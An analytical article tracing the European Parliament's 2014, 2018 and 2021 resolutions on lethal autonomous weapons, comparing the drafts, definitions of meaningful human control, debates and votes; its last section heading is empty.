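# European Parliament resolutions on lethal autonomous weapons, 2014 to 2021

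## The Parliament's powers and the 2014 resolution on armed drones

Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) are weapons that select and attack targets without meaningful human control. Control is meaningful if people exercise enough judgement over both steps and have enough power to intervene. LAWS have no agreed legal definition. The European Parliament, the directly elected chamber of the European Union, addressed the subject in three main texts: a resolution on armed drones in February 2014, a resolution calling for an international ban in September 2018, and guidelines on military artificial intelligence in January 2021. None of these texts was binding on governments. The 2014 resolution is about the killing of suspected terrorists by remote control and contains a single clause on autonomous weapons.

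### What a resolution can do

A resolution is a formal statement of Parliament's opinion. Members vote on it, and the President of Parliament sends it to the institutions it addresses. In foreign and defence policy, the institutions do not have to act on it. The EU treaties rule out legislation in this field, and decisions belong to the Council, which is made up of the member states' governments and acts unanimously on most such questions. The High Representative, the EU's foreign policy chief, must consult Parliament on the main choices and duly consider its views, but need not follow them. A government that disagrees with a resolution can keep its policy. On 28 March 2014, a month after Parliament's drones vote, the United Kingdom, then a member state, voted against a resolution on armed drones in the UN Human Rights Council. The UK government explained in *Human Rights Council, Geneva*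 (2014) that it considered existing international law sufficient to cover these aircraft.

Parliament is much stronger in ordinary EU lawmaking, where a law needs the agreement of both Parliament and the Council. The two also settle the EU's annual budget together, and programmes that fund research or support industry need Parliament's vote. The European Parliament's *Minutes* (2014) for 27 February record that members voted on a draft directive about cross-border criminal investigations and gave the consent that the EU needed to conclude a timber agreement with Indonesia. In the same sitting they passed the drones resolution, which had no legal effect. Parliament can therefore help to write the conditions on EU money for developing weapons, as it later did for the European Defence Fund, but it has no vote on how member states' armed forces use them.

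### The weapons talks in Geneva

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a 1980 UN treaty on weapons that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately. Its prohibitions are in separate protocols, such as the one on blinding lasers, and each protocol binds only the states that accept it. In November 2013 the treaty's member states instructed their chair to convene an informal meeting of experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). According to Digital Watch's overview of the talks, *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, experts met informally in 2014, 2015 and 2016. The states then set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which has held the formal talks since 2017.

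All these bodies decide by consensus, without a vote. A proposal passes if nobody formally objects, so one state can block a new protocol, a stronger mandate or the wording of a report. In 2021, according to Digital Watch, the group could not agree on how to write up its own discussions, and the chair's summary went into an annex. Even a united EU could therefore not obtain a ban in Geneva if any other military power objected.

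### Remote control and autonomy

The armed drones in use in 2014 were aircraft flown by remote pilots. Software could hold a drone's course and altitude, but a person selected the target and released the missile. Selecting and attacking targets are a weapon's critical functions, and autonomy here refers only to those functions. Once a person switches on an autonomous weapon, its software compares sensor data with a stored description of a target and fires when the two match. The same airframe could serve as either kind of weapon, and an autonomous weapon need not be an aircraft.

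Armed drones and autonomous weapons therefore raise different legal problems. In a drone strike, a person has chosen the victim, so the dispute is over whether the killing was lawful and who will answer for it. With an autonomous weapon, it is also uncertain whether the machine can tell a fighter from a civilian, and whether anyone decided to kill that particular person. Members of Parliament did not always distinguish between the two. In the debate of 26 February 2014, which the European Parliament's *Stosowanie uzbrojonych dronów* (2014) reproduces in full, the Portuguese socialist Ana Gomes described drones as both semi-autonomous and remotely operated. The Finnish member Sampo Terho was more exact, arguing that a drone strike does not differ morally from one by a manned aircraft as long as a human makes the decision.

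### The complaint about targeted killing

Parliament adopted the resolution on 27 February 2014 by 534 votes to 49, with 10 abstentions, according to its official summary, *Resolution on the use of armed drones* (2014). Five political groups, which unite like-minded members from different countries, had proposed it: the centre-right EPP, the centre-left S&D, the liberal ALDE, the Greens/EFA and the left-wing GUE/NGL.

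Their complaint appears in the European Parliament's *Joint motion for a resolution on the use of armed drones* (2014), the draft that the five had agreed on to replace their separate ones. According to the motion, lethal drone operations abroad had increased steeply over a decade, and strikes outside declared conflict zones had killed, injured or traumatised unknown numbers of civilians. The main legal ground was sovereignty, since outside a declared war a state violates international law if it strikes on another's territory without the consent of that state or of the UN Security Council. Parliament added that human rights law prohibits arbitrary killing in any situation, and that international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, does not permit the targeted killing of people in states that are not at war. Governments had to investigate alleged civilian deaths promptly and, if the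 allegations proved correct, punish those responsible and compensate the families. The motion also cites Article 51(2) of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which prohibits violence whose primary purpose is to spread terror among civilians.

These grounds differ in strength. The sovereignty argument fails if the local government has agreed to the strike. Article 51(2) depends on an attack's purpose, and an attack on a militant can terrify a village even if that was not its purpose. The largest dispute was over whether the law of war applied at all. The United States maintained that it was fighting a worldwide armed conflict with al-Qaeda. Barbara Lochbihler, the German Green who chaired Parliament's human rights subcommittee, told the chamber that this was wrong and that the strikes had violated human rights even under the American interpretation. The Greens' draft explicitly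 rejected the American position and mentioned US bases in Germany. The negotiators dropped both passages, and the adopted text does not name the United States, although the blog post *European Parliament passes resolution* (2014) reported the vote as a condemnation of US strikes.

Parliament asked the High Representative, the member states and the Council to oppose and ban extrajudicial targeted killings, to make sure member states neither committed nor assisted unlawful ones, and to bring armed drones into arms control regimes. It also urged the Council to adopt a common position on armed drones, an agreed EU stance that binds the member states. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2017) noted that Parliament had repeated this call several times by June 2017.

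### Where paragraph 2(d) came from

In paragraph 2(d), Parliament asked the same addressees to ban "the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons which enable strikes ...". The Dutch peace organisation PAX, a co-founder of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, believed this was Parliament's first call for such a ban.

Lethal autonomous weapons had become a subject of diplomacy only the year before. In April 2013 Christof Heyns, the UN Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions, published a report on "lethal autonomous robotics", weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. He recommended that states suspend the weapons' development and use until they had agreed on an international framework. The Human Rights Council debated the issue on 30 May, in what PAX describes as the first multilateral debate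 on it. Parliament held a hearing on drones and human rights on 25 April and published a study on 3 May whose title referred to "drones and unmanned robots in warfare". In November, states agreed to open talks in Geneva.

The documents support only a loose connection between these events and paragraph 2(d). Parliament cited Heyns's September 2013 report on drones, not his earlier one on autonomous robotics. It did not mention the CCW, whose first expert meeting was less than three months away. The joint motion cites the 2013 study, but so do the separate drafts of two groups that said nothing about autonomy. Parliament also asked for a ban, whereas Heyns had asked for a pause.

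The separate drafts, all dated 24 February, are better evidence of where the clause on autonomy came from. The Greens claimed the initiative for the resolution as a whole in Greens/EFA's *EU Parliament hits out at illegal use of drones* (2014), and PAX also describes them as its sponsors, but the clause has more than one source. Demands on autonomy appear in the EPP's draft (European Parliament, *Motion for a resolution on the use of armed drones*, 2014), the Greens' draft (European Parliament, *Motion for a resolution on the use of armed drones*, 2014) and the liberals' draft (Slovenian version: European Parliament, *Resolucija Evropskega parlamenta o pravnem okviru za uporabo oboroženih brezpilotnih letal*, 2014).

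| Draft | Object | Demand |
|---|---|---|
| EPP | Decisions to use lethal force that drones take autonomously | Make them illegal |
| Greens/EFA | "Possible future fully automatic weapons systems" that strike without human intervention | Work towards a ban on research, development, procurement and export |
| ALDE | Fully autonomous weapons | Ban development, production and use |
| Joint motion, 25 February | Fully autonomous weapons that strike without human intervention | Ban development, production and use |

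The final clause appears to combine the liberals' demand with the Greens' description. The S&D group also tabled a draft, so the liberals may not have been the only group to use their wording. The final clause is more direct than the Greens' draft, which only sought to "work towards" a ban on weapons that might one day exist. It is also narrower, because it omits research and exports. After the vote, the Greens' security spokesperson, Tarja Cronberg, nevertheless told the press that research on such weapons needed to stop.

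The other two drafts contain no demand on autonomy. GUE/NGL wanted a treaty against all armed drones (European Parliament, *Résolution du Parlement européen sur l'utilisation de drones armés*, 2014). The conservative ECR group defended drones as precise weapons that spare civilians (European Parliament, *Rezoluția Parlamentului European referitoare la utilizarea dronelor înarmate*, 2014) and took no part in the joint motion.

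The Left did get one addition into the adopted text, the European Parliament's *Utilisation de drones armés* (2014): a recital, in the wording of the Left's draft, recalling that the EU budget may not pay for military operations. The record of the vote, the European Parliament's *Utilizzo di droni armati* (2014), shows that Maria Eleni Koppa of the S&D orally proposed deleting a call for the "international prohibition of combat drones" from an amendment. Her proposal failed, but the adopted text does not contain the call. Parliament thus wanted rules on the use of armed drones but a complete ban on autonomous weapons.

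### The debate of 26 February

Dimitrios Kourkoulas spoke for the Council, whose presidency Greece then held, and stood in for the High Representative, Catherine Ashton. Most of the speech concerned surveillance, air safety and the European drone industry. Kourkoulas spoke only briefly about the law, saying that any use of drones had to comply with European and international law and that "It is not the technology, but rather its use, that is key." Six of the 17 members who then spoke raised autonomous weapons. Kourkoulas, who had not mentioned these weapons in the opening speech, did not mention them in the reply either, but said that ethical frameworks on human rights already existed and that the EU would examine new technology against them.

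The Council's principle suits a remotely piloted drone, which a person can use lawfully or unlawfully. It is hard to reconcile with paragraph 2(d), which presupposes that one kind of weapon is unacceptable however it is used. Michael Gahler, for the EPP, came closest to giving a reason for that view, saying that a human being, never an algorithm, must always judge whether a strike respects international law. Koppa thought it unacceptable even to discuss developing such weapons. Her party colleague Richard Howitt wanted Parliament only to "express scepticism" about them. Sarah Ludford, the only liberal to speak, did not mention the subject, although her group's wording had prevailed.

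### What the clause left open

Parliament did not define "fully autonomous", and the phrase "without human intervention" does not settle the meaning, because somebody switches on every weapon. For example, a crew launches the Israeli Harpy, a flying munition, towards an area where it searches for radar signals and dives on the source by itself. Whether a human has intervened depends on whether the launch counts as intervention. Read strictly, the clause could also cover the Goalkeeper gun on Dutch warships, which can detect and shoot down incoming missiles automatically. A lenient reading could exclude every weapon that existed at the time, as the Greens seem to have assumed. Parliament first defined these weapons by their critical functions in 2018.

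The clause also does not specify whether the ban should take the form of national laws, a treaty or a Council decision. The common position that Parliament requested in paragraph 3 was to cover only armed drones.

The 534 votes are hard to read as a considered judgement on autonomy. The groups tabled their drafts on a Monday, merged them on Tuesday and voted on Thursday, without a committee report. The nine recitals contain no reason for the ban. In the European Parliament's *Användningen av bestyckade drönare* (2014), 29 members explain their votes, and only two mention autonomous weapons, in words close to those of the clause itself. According to UNA-UK, a British association that supports the United Nations, drones had barely featured in Parliament until then.

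Still, the clause had deliberate support. Three groups had put a similar demand into their own drafts before negotiations began, and by the blog's count they supplied 341 of the 593 votes cast. Of the 49 votes against, 31 came from the ECR, which objected to criticism of drones. At least one came from the left, from Inês Cristina Zuber of GUE/NGL, who thought the text whitewashed American killings. None of the opponents who explained their votes defended autonomous weapons. Members probably did widely agree that a human should take the decision to kill. It is harder to tell how far they agreed beyond that, since the joint motion was signed by both Koppa, who would not even discuss such weapons, and Howitt, who was merely sceptical of them.

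## The September 2018 resolution on autonomous weapons

Between 2014 and 2018 Parliament repeatedly raised autonomous weapons, but in texts about other subjects. The Greens' draft of the 2018 resolution, *Resolutie van het Europees Parlement over autonome wapensystemen* (Bütikofer, Valero and colleagues, 2018), cited three of these texts as calls for a ban: a recommendation of July 2016 on the UN General Assembly, a resolution of December 2017 on human rights worldwide, and a negotiating position of March 2018 on EU subsidies for the defence industry. Parliament called for a ban again in July 2018, by 390 votes to 103 with 110 abstentions, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Parliamentary actions in Europe*. That text was a recommendation on the whole agenda of the next General Assembly, so the 103 members who voted against it may not have objected to the passage on weapons.

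On 12 September 2018 the European Parliament adopted a resolution devoted entirely to autonomous weapons, by 566 votes to 47 with 73 abstentions. Parliament's official summary of the resolution is titled *Resolution on autonomous weapon systems* (2018).

### The definition and the demands

*Heed the European Parliament's Call* (Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, 2018) reproduces the resolution's definition of LAWS as weapons that lack meaningful human control over "the critical functions of selecting and attacking individual targets". The 2014 clause depended on whether a human intervened at all, whereas this definition depends on whether human control is good enough and covers both functions. The word "individual" suggests that a commander who chooses only an area or a type of target has not yet selected the target. Parliament did not define "meaningful human control".

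Parliament asked the High Representative, the member states and the Council for a common position before the CCW states met about ten weeks later, in November 2018. The position had to ensure meaningful human control over the critical functions, "including during deployment" (quoted in Conn, 2018, *European Parliament Passes Resolution Supporting a Ban on Killer Robots*). Control exercised only before deployment would not meet that standard, but the Dutch government regarded good programming at that stage as sufficient, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots.

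Parliament urged the High Representative, the member states and the Council to work towards "international negotiations on a legally binding instrument prohibiting lethal autonomous weapons systems". Its 2014 call for a ban had not specified a treaty.

The remaining demand concerned funding. Parliament recalled its March 2018 position, which excluded autonomous weapons from a subsidy programme for the defence industry, and said it was willing to take a similar line on the European Defence Fund, the EU's programme for military research and development from 2021. Greens/EFA's *European Parliament to call for a ban on killer robots* (2018) presented this as a call to keep the Fund's money out of such research altogether. The clause is more cautious, since Parliament only announced how it meant to negotiate. But this was the one demand Parliament could pursue with its own lawmaking powers, because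 it depended on governments for the common position and the treaty.

### The reasons and the open letters

Parliament's main reason was that humans are accountable for decisions over life and death, so they have to be involved in making them. With an autonomous weapon, several people contribute to an attack, but none of them chooses its victim. An officer may send a weapon into an area without knowing which vehicle it will hit, and the programmer may have finished work years before. In the debate (European Parliament, *Verbatim report of proceedings*, 2018), the Romanian liberal Norica Nicolai warned that an absence of moral and legal responsibility could lead to abuse and global insecurity. Fabio Massimo Castaldo, for the Eurosceptic EFDD group, doubted that anyone could identify the one person truly responsible for a crime against innocent people.

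Parliament added that a weapon could malfunction because of badly written code, or because an enemy state or a non-state group had hacked it. These risks are real but less specific to autonomy, since a remotely piloted drone also runs on software and its radio link gives an attacker an additional way in. The argument is stronger if it is about consequences, because when nobody supervises the individual attacks, a faulty or hijacked weapon can repeat the same mistake until it runs out of ammunition.

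The fear of an "unprecedented and uncontrolled arms race" would be a reason to ban autonomous weapons even if they all worked perfectly, because each state would have to match the speed of its rivals' machines. It is also a reason to seek a treaty, since a European ban would not stop a race between other powers.

Parliament supported its position by citing people who build the technology. *European Parliament Passes Resolution on Autonomous Weapons* (2018), published by CHAI, a Californian centre for AI research, quotes the passage that cites their open letters. More than 3,000 researchers in artificial intelligence and robotics signed one in July 2015, and 116 founders of leading companies in the field signed another on 21 August 2017. Parliament also cited a pledge by 240 technology organisations and 3,089 individuals never to develop, produce or use lethal autonomous weapons.

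The founders had addressed their letter to the UN. As Bütikofer and colleagues summarised it, they asked governments to prevent an arms race and warned of a third revolution in warfare, with conflicts on an unprecedented scale and too fast for humans to comprehend. The letters are good evidence that specialists considered such weapons feasible and dangerous, but weaker evidence on whether states would obey a ban, because robotics engineers have no special knowledge of that question.

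### How the Greens and the EPP reached a joint text

Members tabled seven drafts. Those from the Greens and the EPP differed widely, including in the sources they cited. The Greens cited the first two letters, the Red Cross, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, and the 2013 report by the UN rapporteur Christof Heyns, which Parliament had left out in 2014. They also cited the European Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body that had called for a ban in May 2017. The EPP cited only Parliament's own texts and the contributions of the EU and other states to the talks in Geneva.

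Gahler, Preda and colleagues (2018) wrote in the EPP's *Motion for a resolution on autonomous weapon systems* that fully autonomous lethal weapons did not yet exist. They proposed calling a weapon autonomous only if its makers had specifically designed it to modify its own built-in logic, disregard its original tasking and change its rules of engagement without human interaction. Few armed forces would order such a weapon, because commanders want weapons to carry out their assigned tasks. A ban based on this definition would therefore have covered almost no weapon that a government was likely to build.

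The EPP also warned that Europe could lose its technological edge and an advantage on future battlefields if it adopted "too many self-imposed restrictions" while other major powers rejected similar rules. The Greens wanted to prevent research as well as development and production.

| Subject | Greens/EFA draft | EPP draft | Adopted text |
|---|---|---|---|
| What makes a weapon autonomous | It selects and attacks targets without meaningful human intervention | Its design lets it rewrite its logic, disregard its tasking and change its rules of engagement | No meaningful human control over selecting and attacking individual targets |
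| What makes control meaningful | No definition | The operator can change the task or end the attack | No definition |
| Common position | Before November 2018 | No deadline | Before November 2018 |
| International ban | Yes | No | Talks on a binding prohibition |
| Activities to prevent | Research, development and production | None | Development and production |
| EU money | Repeat the March 2018 position | No demand | Repeat the March 2018 position |
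| Weapons already in service | Not mentioned | None operated by EU forces or their allies are LAWS | None operated by EU forces are LAWS |
| Defences against missiles | Not mentioned | Not LAWS | Not LAWS |
| Europe's technological edge | Not mentioned | Warning against self-imposed limits | Not mentioned |
| Operators' training | Not mentioned | Rigorous legal and ethical training | Not mentioned |

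Most of Parliament's demands thus followed the Greens' position, though the EPP secured limits on what they covered. The EPP gave up its definition and its warning, and accepted a ban that was not in its own draft. In return, the joint text kept the EPP draft's exclusions for automated and remotely operated systems and for weapons designed to defend ships, forces and populations against missiles and similar threats. The Greens lost the word "research", although Parliament still announced in a press release, reprinted by the news site Scoop, that members wanted to prevent development and production.

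The deal was easier to reach because Parliament declared that EU forces operated no LAWS, so it was asking member states to renounce only future weapons. The EPP's draft had extended this declaration to the EU's allies, but the resolution did not, so the United States could not read it as confirming that its own arsenal contained none.

Other groups contributed too. Neither the Greens' draft nor the EPP's includes the pledge by 240 organisations or the passage on badly written code and hacking.

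### The definitions applied to two weapons

In practice, the definitions differ in how they treat weapons that were already in use. In March 2016, an expert meeting near Geneva had discussed missile defences and loitering munitions, which circle an area while looking for a target, under the heading of autonomy in the critical functions. Its proceedings were published as *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016).

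Once the crew of a ship switches a missile-defence gun such as the Goalkeeper to automatic mode, the gun can fire without anyone approving the individual shot. Its radar detects a fast object approaching, its computer checks the object's speed and course against stored criteria, and the gun fires, all within seconds.

The gun is a doubtful case under the 2014 wording, because switching it on may count as human intervention and shooting down a missile may not count as a "strike". It is clearly legal under the EPP's definition, because it applies the criteria its makers set and cannot change them.

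Taken alone, the adopted definition could cover the gun, since the machine selects and attacks individual targets. Parliament made an exception for defences against missiles, which do not count as LAWS, but said that a human operator should decide whether to fire at an aircraft with people on board. A crew that left the gun in automatic mode while crewed aircraft were in range could therefore go against the resolution, even though the gun itself is permitted.

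The other weapon is a munition that searches for its own target, such as the Harpy. According to *AWS, International Crises, and Anticipatory Self-Defense* (2020), soldiers launch it towards an area where they expect enemy radars, and it can then find targets autonomously.

The 2014 wording is ambiguous in this case too. Under the EPP's definition, the munition is clearly not autonomous, because although it picks its own target, it never departs from its task of destroying radars. This case most clearly shows how narrow the EPP's definition was, since a machine could choose all its targets and still fall outside it.

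Under the adopted definition, the munition is most likely a LAWS. The soldiers chose an area, a time and a class of target, but the munition selected the individual radar. No exception applies, because the munition is used for attack rather than defence. Parliament's assurance about weapons already in service would not cover a European army that bought the munition later.

The answer changes if an operator watches through a camera and approves the target before the munition attacks, because a person then controls both critical functions. The answer is uncertain if the operator cannot choose the target but can call off the attack. That power would have met the EPP's standard of meaningful control, but Parliament left that standard out and did not replace it, so a government could still argue that an abort button satisfied the resolution. The British socialist Neena Gill noticed this gap and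 asked the High Representative, Federica Mogherini, what type and degree of control the EU meant. Mogherini replied that the definition of these weapons was not yet fully clear and that human control was the key element to define, but she did not define it.

PACE, the parliamentary assembly of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, later had similar trouble with automatic weapons. It considered a draft resolution that used the Red Cross's definition, under which any weapon that selects and attacks targets without human intervention is autonomous. Read literally, this definition includes the ship's gun, but the drafters concluded that it excluded automatic systems, whose behaviour people have programmed in advance. This distinction is hard to apply because the munition's behaviour is also programmed in advance.

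### The objection that Europe would disarm alone

Members debated the resolution on 11 September, the day before the vote. Anna Fotyga, for the conservative ECR group, made the most direct case against a ban. She cited experts and NATO representatives who had recently told Parliament's defence subcommittee that no Western democracy possessed a fully autonomous lethal weapon. She concluded that the threat came mainly from authoritarian regimes, which by their nature tend not to submit to international law. Fotyga argued that a ban could become a tool of international manipulation, since it would restrain only the states that keep their promises.

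Bogdan Zdrojewski of the EPP made a milder version of the argument. Zdrojewski accepted that people must control autonomous weapons and be accountable for their use, but opposed any rule that would stop work on them, arguing that such a rule would harm Europe's security. The EPP had just co-sponsored a resolution against developing and producing LAWS. The two positions are compatible only if "autonomous weapons" in Zdrojewski's speech also includes weapons that remain under human control.

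Nobody answered Fotyga by name, but Reinhard Bütikofer, speaking for the Greens, came closest to a reply. He argued that as the EU took on more responsibility for security, it had to show that it would act on its own principles. This argument supports restraint whatever others do, but it will persuade only people who already think that delegating the decision to kill is wrong in itself. Bütikofer also argued on security grounds, as Fotyga had, that once such weapons existed, states could probably not keep them from non-state groups. If he is right, Europe has a security interest in preventing their production anywhere, but it does not follow that Europe gains by abstaining while others produce them.

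Arne Lietz, a German Social Democrat, pointed to the international ban on chemical weapons as both a warning and an encouragement. The comparison helps answer the claim that a ban is pointless if some regimes break it, since most governments still think the chemical weapons ban is worth having. But autonomy is largely a matter of software, which is harder for inspectors to find than chemicals and the plants that make them.

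Closing the debate, Mogherini partly conceded the objection. She said governments should first agree on what they wanted to achieve and only then on the legal form, or the result might be "an empty instrument" without the support of the states that mattered most. The EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service, wrote in *Autonomous weapons must remain under human control, Mogherini says at European Parliament* (2018) that Parliament's resolution reflected the EU position she had set out. The resolution matched her position on human control, but she had not endorsed a ban.

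Fotyga's objection is weakest against Parliament's call for talks in Geneva. The major military powers take part there and any of them can block a text, so the danger is that nothing happens rather than that Europe disarms alone. The objection has more force against a common position and a refusal of EU money, because both would bind only Europeans. How much they would disadvantage Europe depends on how much speed an army loses by keeping a person in charge of targeting. That loss is most obviously unacceptable in missile defence, which Parliament had exempted.

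Resistance to a common position also came from inside the EU. Ana Gomes, speaking for the S&D, named France and the United Kingdom as reluctant governments and mentioned their experimental combat drones, the nEUROn and the Taranis. Since the Council decides such matters unanimously, either country could have blocked the position Parliament wanted by November.

### The vote

About 82 per cent of the members who voted supported the resolution, compared with 90 per cent in 2014. The share fell because abstentions rose from 10 to 73, while the number of opponents barely changed, from 49 to 47.

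Parliament's English summary and Agence Europe's *European Parliament defends ban on autonomous weapons systems* list the EPP, the S&D, ALDE, the Greens, GUE/NGL and the EFDD as sponsors. Parliament's French summary, *Résolution sur les systèmes d’armes autonomes* (2018), adds the ECR. Fotyga's speech makes the shorter list more plausible, though a group can sign a compromise and still criticise part of it.

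The broad coalition makes the result a stronger sign of agreement than the 2014 vote, in which a single clause on autonomy passed as part of a resolution on drones. Even so, the European Parliament's *Result of roll-call votes* (2018) lists only one roll call on the resolution, covering the whole joint text. Members who wanted a common position but not a treaty, or a treaty but no limits on EU funding, had to vote for or against the whole text or abstain.

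## The January 2021 guidelines on military AI

Parliament adopted its third main text on autonomous weapons on 20 January 2021, by 364 votes to 274 with 52 abstentions. The text, resolution 2020/2013(INI), gives guidelines on military and civilian uses of artificial intelligence. For civilian uses, it asks for human oversight of AI in courts and health care, a ban on mass social scoring by public authorities, and a study of whether to suspend facial recognition in public places.

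### A year in committee

The 2021 text began as a report by the Legal Affairs Committee, whereas those of 2014 and 2018 were joint motions. In January 2020, the committee chose Gilles Lebreton, a French member of the right-wing Identity and Democracy (ID) group, to write the report. According to Parltrack, a website that follows Parliament's files, six other groups each assigned a member to monitor the drafting. The Foreign Affairs Committee contributed an opinion, a set of paragraphs it wanted the Legal Affairs Committee to include. Urmas Paet, an Estonian liberal, was responsible for the opinion, and Anna Fotyga, who had spoken against a ban in 2018, followed it for the ECR.

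Lebreton's draft appeared in July 2020. The Legal Affairs Committee approved an amended version on 10 December by 16 votes to 4, according to the European Parliament's press release *Artificial Intelligence*. The full Parliament then made no substantive changes. The European Parliament's *Results of Votes* (2021) shows that members rejected the only amendment and kept every passage put to a separate vote. The committee's version, Lebreton's *Rapport sur l’intelligence artificielle* (2021), is therefore a reliable guide to what Parliament adopted.

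### The rules for military AI

Parliament's basic rule was that AI may assist human decisions but not replace them. Under paragraph 27, as quoted by the defence publisher Janes, the decision to select a target and attack it "must always be made by a human exercising meaningful control and judgement". Paragraph 3, which covers both military and civilian AI, requires that a person be able to correct, halt or disable a system at any time, for example if it behaves unexpectedly or if an outsider attacks or acquires it.

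An operator who approves whatever the machine recommends would satisfy the basic rule only formally. In paragraph 22, Parliament warned of this risk when people rely solely on machine-generated data, profiles and recommendations. It wanted an independent authority to audit high-risk military systems periodically. In paragraph 26, it added that operators must fully understand the situation, notice when circumstances change, and be able to intervene in an attack or stop it. It did not say how much time operators need for this, although two seconds would hardly be enough to check a target.

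Under the guidelines, states, parties to a conflict and individuals are responsible for everything an AI system does, including its accidental and unwanted effects, and it must be possible to identify the person behind each decision. This responds to the worry, prominent in the 2018 debate, that nobody would be accountable for a machine's crimes. But Parliament did not explain how to divide the blame among a programmer, a commander and an operator when each has done their job properly.

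Under paragraph 30, military AI must be able to tell combatants from non-combatants and recognise when a fighter is surrendering or out of action. Under paragraph 31, AI must not be able to make autonomous decisions that involve the legal principles of distinction, proportionality and precaution. The two rules are compatible if the machine classifies what its sensors detect and a person decides what to do about it. Paragraph 30 is too broad as written, because it also covers software that has no need to recognise a surrender, such as software that plans fuel deliveries.

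In paragraph 94, Parliament said that defence AI should be "responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable", as quoted in *European Parliament’s Report on Artificial Intelligence*. The US Defense Department had adopted the same five adjectives, in the same order, in February 2020. Under the American definitions of these terms, staff must exercise appropriate judgement and care, and take steps to minimise unintended bias. They must also understand the technology and be able to audit how it was made. Systems need well-defined uses and testing throughout their lives, and the department must be able to disengage or deactivate any that behave in unintended ways.

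Parliament did not define the five words, though other paragraphs cover much of the same content as the American principles. The main difference is that Parliament required that a human be able to switch a system off at any time, whereas the American principle requires only that someone or something can. The American principles also do not ban any type of weapon. Parliament wanted common standards with allies so that their forces could operate together. A shared vocabulary may help with that, but the two sides could still disagree about which weapons to allow.

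### A ban and a "last resort"

Parliament repeated its 2018 position more than once. In paragraph 27, it recalled its call for a common position and for negotiations on a prohibition, and restated its 2018 definition of LAWS. In paragraph 29, it insisted "on the need for an EU-wide strategy against LAWS" and on a ban on "killer robots".

Under paragraph 34, LAWS "should be used only as a last resort" and are "lawful only if ...". A person must be able to take command of the weapon at any moment. The paragraph ends with a ban, without exception, on systems entirely outside human control and oversight.

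| Paragraph | Content | Separate vote (for, against, abstentions) |
|---|---|---|
| 27 | 2018 definition; call for a ban; a human decides on target and attack | None |
| 29 | EU strategy against LAWS and ban on "killer robots" | None |
| 33 | The arms race in LAWS is moving faster than common rules | 396, 274, 23 |
| 34, disputed words | LAWS only as a last resort and under strict human control | 360, 314, 19 |
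| 34, the rest | Ban on systems entirely outside human control | 664, 8, 19 |
| 37 | LAWS only in specified cases, under published procedures | 362, 301, 30 |
| 39 | LAWS to come under the Arms Trade Treaty | None |
| 50 | A mechanism to enforce rules against the spread of LAWS | 417, 215, 61 |

Taken literally, paragraphs 27 and 34 make all LAWS unlawful. LAWS are by definition weapons without meaningful human control, but they are lawful only under strict human control. No weapon can meet both conditions, so the last resort would never arise. This reading preserves the ban but makes other paragraphs pointless. In paragraph 37, Parliament wanted each state to set out in advance when it may use LAWS and who authorises them, which would be unnecessary if LAWS were always illegal. These documents were to be open to the public or at least to the state's national parliament. Parliament also suggested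 adding LAWS to the weapons covered by the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates international transfers of conventional arms.

Parliament more likely used "LAWS" in two senses. The definition in paragraph 27 covers only weapons without meaningful control, while paragraphs 34 to 40 seem to cover any lethal weapon with a high degree of autonomy, supervised or not. The ban at the end of paragraph 34 supports this reading, since it singles out systems entirely beyond human control as if they were one type of LAWS among several. So does paragraph 41, which denies European Defence Fund money to LAWS "without meaningful human control", a qualification that would be redundant under the paragraph 27 definition.

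On this reading, Parliament wanted to prohibit uncontrolled weapons and regulate the others. According to the European Student Think Tank's *Towards Comprehensive Regulation* (2025), UN Secretary-General António Guterres later made the same division explicitly, calling for a treaty that would prohibit weapons that function without human control or oversight and cannot comply with humanitarian law, and would "regulate all other types of autonomous weapons systems". PACE gave a legal reason for such regulation. The European Convention on Human Rights requires states to protect the right to life by law, so a state that uses these weapons must define the limited circumstances in which it authorises them. Parliament's paragraph 37 would serve that purpose.

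Separating the two senses leaves some conflict, because the paragraphs also set different standards of control. For example, the radar-hunting munition from the 2018 comparison might have a radio link that lets an operator take over or call off the attack. The munition finds a radar by itself and dives on it while the operator watches. This could be lawful as a last resort under paragraph 34, because a human can take command at any time, but not under paragraph 27, because no human decided to attack that particular radar. Without the link, the munition would not meet either standard.

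In 2018, Parliament had left open whether an abort button amounts to meaningful control. The 2021 guidelines thus gave two answers. Paragraphs 3, 26 and 34 restored something close to the EPP's test, which Parliament had dropped in 2018.

"Last resort" is also undefined. It could mean that a commander must try other weapons first, or that a state may use LAWS only when its survival is at stake. The most obvious candidate for such use is missile defence, which Parliament exempted in 2018 but not in 2021. A ship's automatic gun would probably pass the test of strict control, because the crew can switch it off. But if the gun counts as a LAWS in the broader sense, the crew could use it only as a last resort, which is a tighter limit than in 2018.

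In paragraph 1, Parliament also asked the Commission to define an AI system as autonomous if it uses predetermined instructions without being limited to them, while still pursuing its assigned goal. The radar-hunting munition does little more than compare signals with stored patterns, so it might not be "autonomous" under paragraph 1 even though it is an autonomous weapon under paragraph 27.

### How the contradiction got into the text

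The drafting history suggests that members combined rules written with different ideas in mind. *European Parliament’s New Guidelines on Military and Non-Military use of AI* quotes a sentence from Lebreton's July draft that already treated LAWS as legal if control was strict enough for a human to take over command at any time. Under that sentence, only systems without any human control had to be banned. It does not contain the words "last resort", which were in the text by the time the committee voted in December.

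Other passages resemble amendments that members of the Foreign Affairs Committee had proposed. One, recorded by Parltrack, reaffirmed support for the Geneva expert group and called for new international rules preventing the development, use and proliferation of LAWS. Much of it reappears in paragraph 49. Another stated that Parliament had called for a ban in 2014 and 2018. A third would have invited Russia and the United States, "the main developers" of LAWS, to stop designing, prototyping and producing them. The resolution omits this invitation and refers only to the main military powers.

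In paragraph 7, Parliament called on AI researchers to build "this principle" into military systems, but the preceding paragraph is about Europe's security and contains no obvious principle. In the Foreign Affairs Committee's draft, the same request followed a sentence on the Martens Clause, the rule that humanity and public conscience limit warfare even where no treaty applies. Somebody evidently moved the request without the sentence that explained it. The conflict over LAWS may well have a similar origin, although it could also be the result of a deliberate compromise.

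### The vote and its meaning

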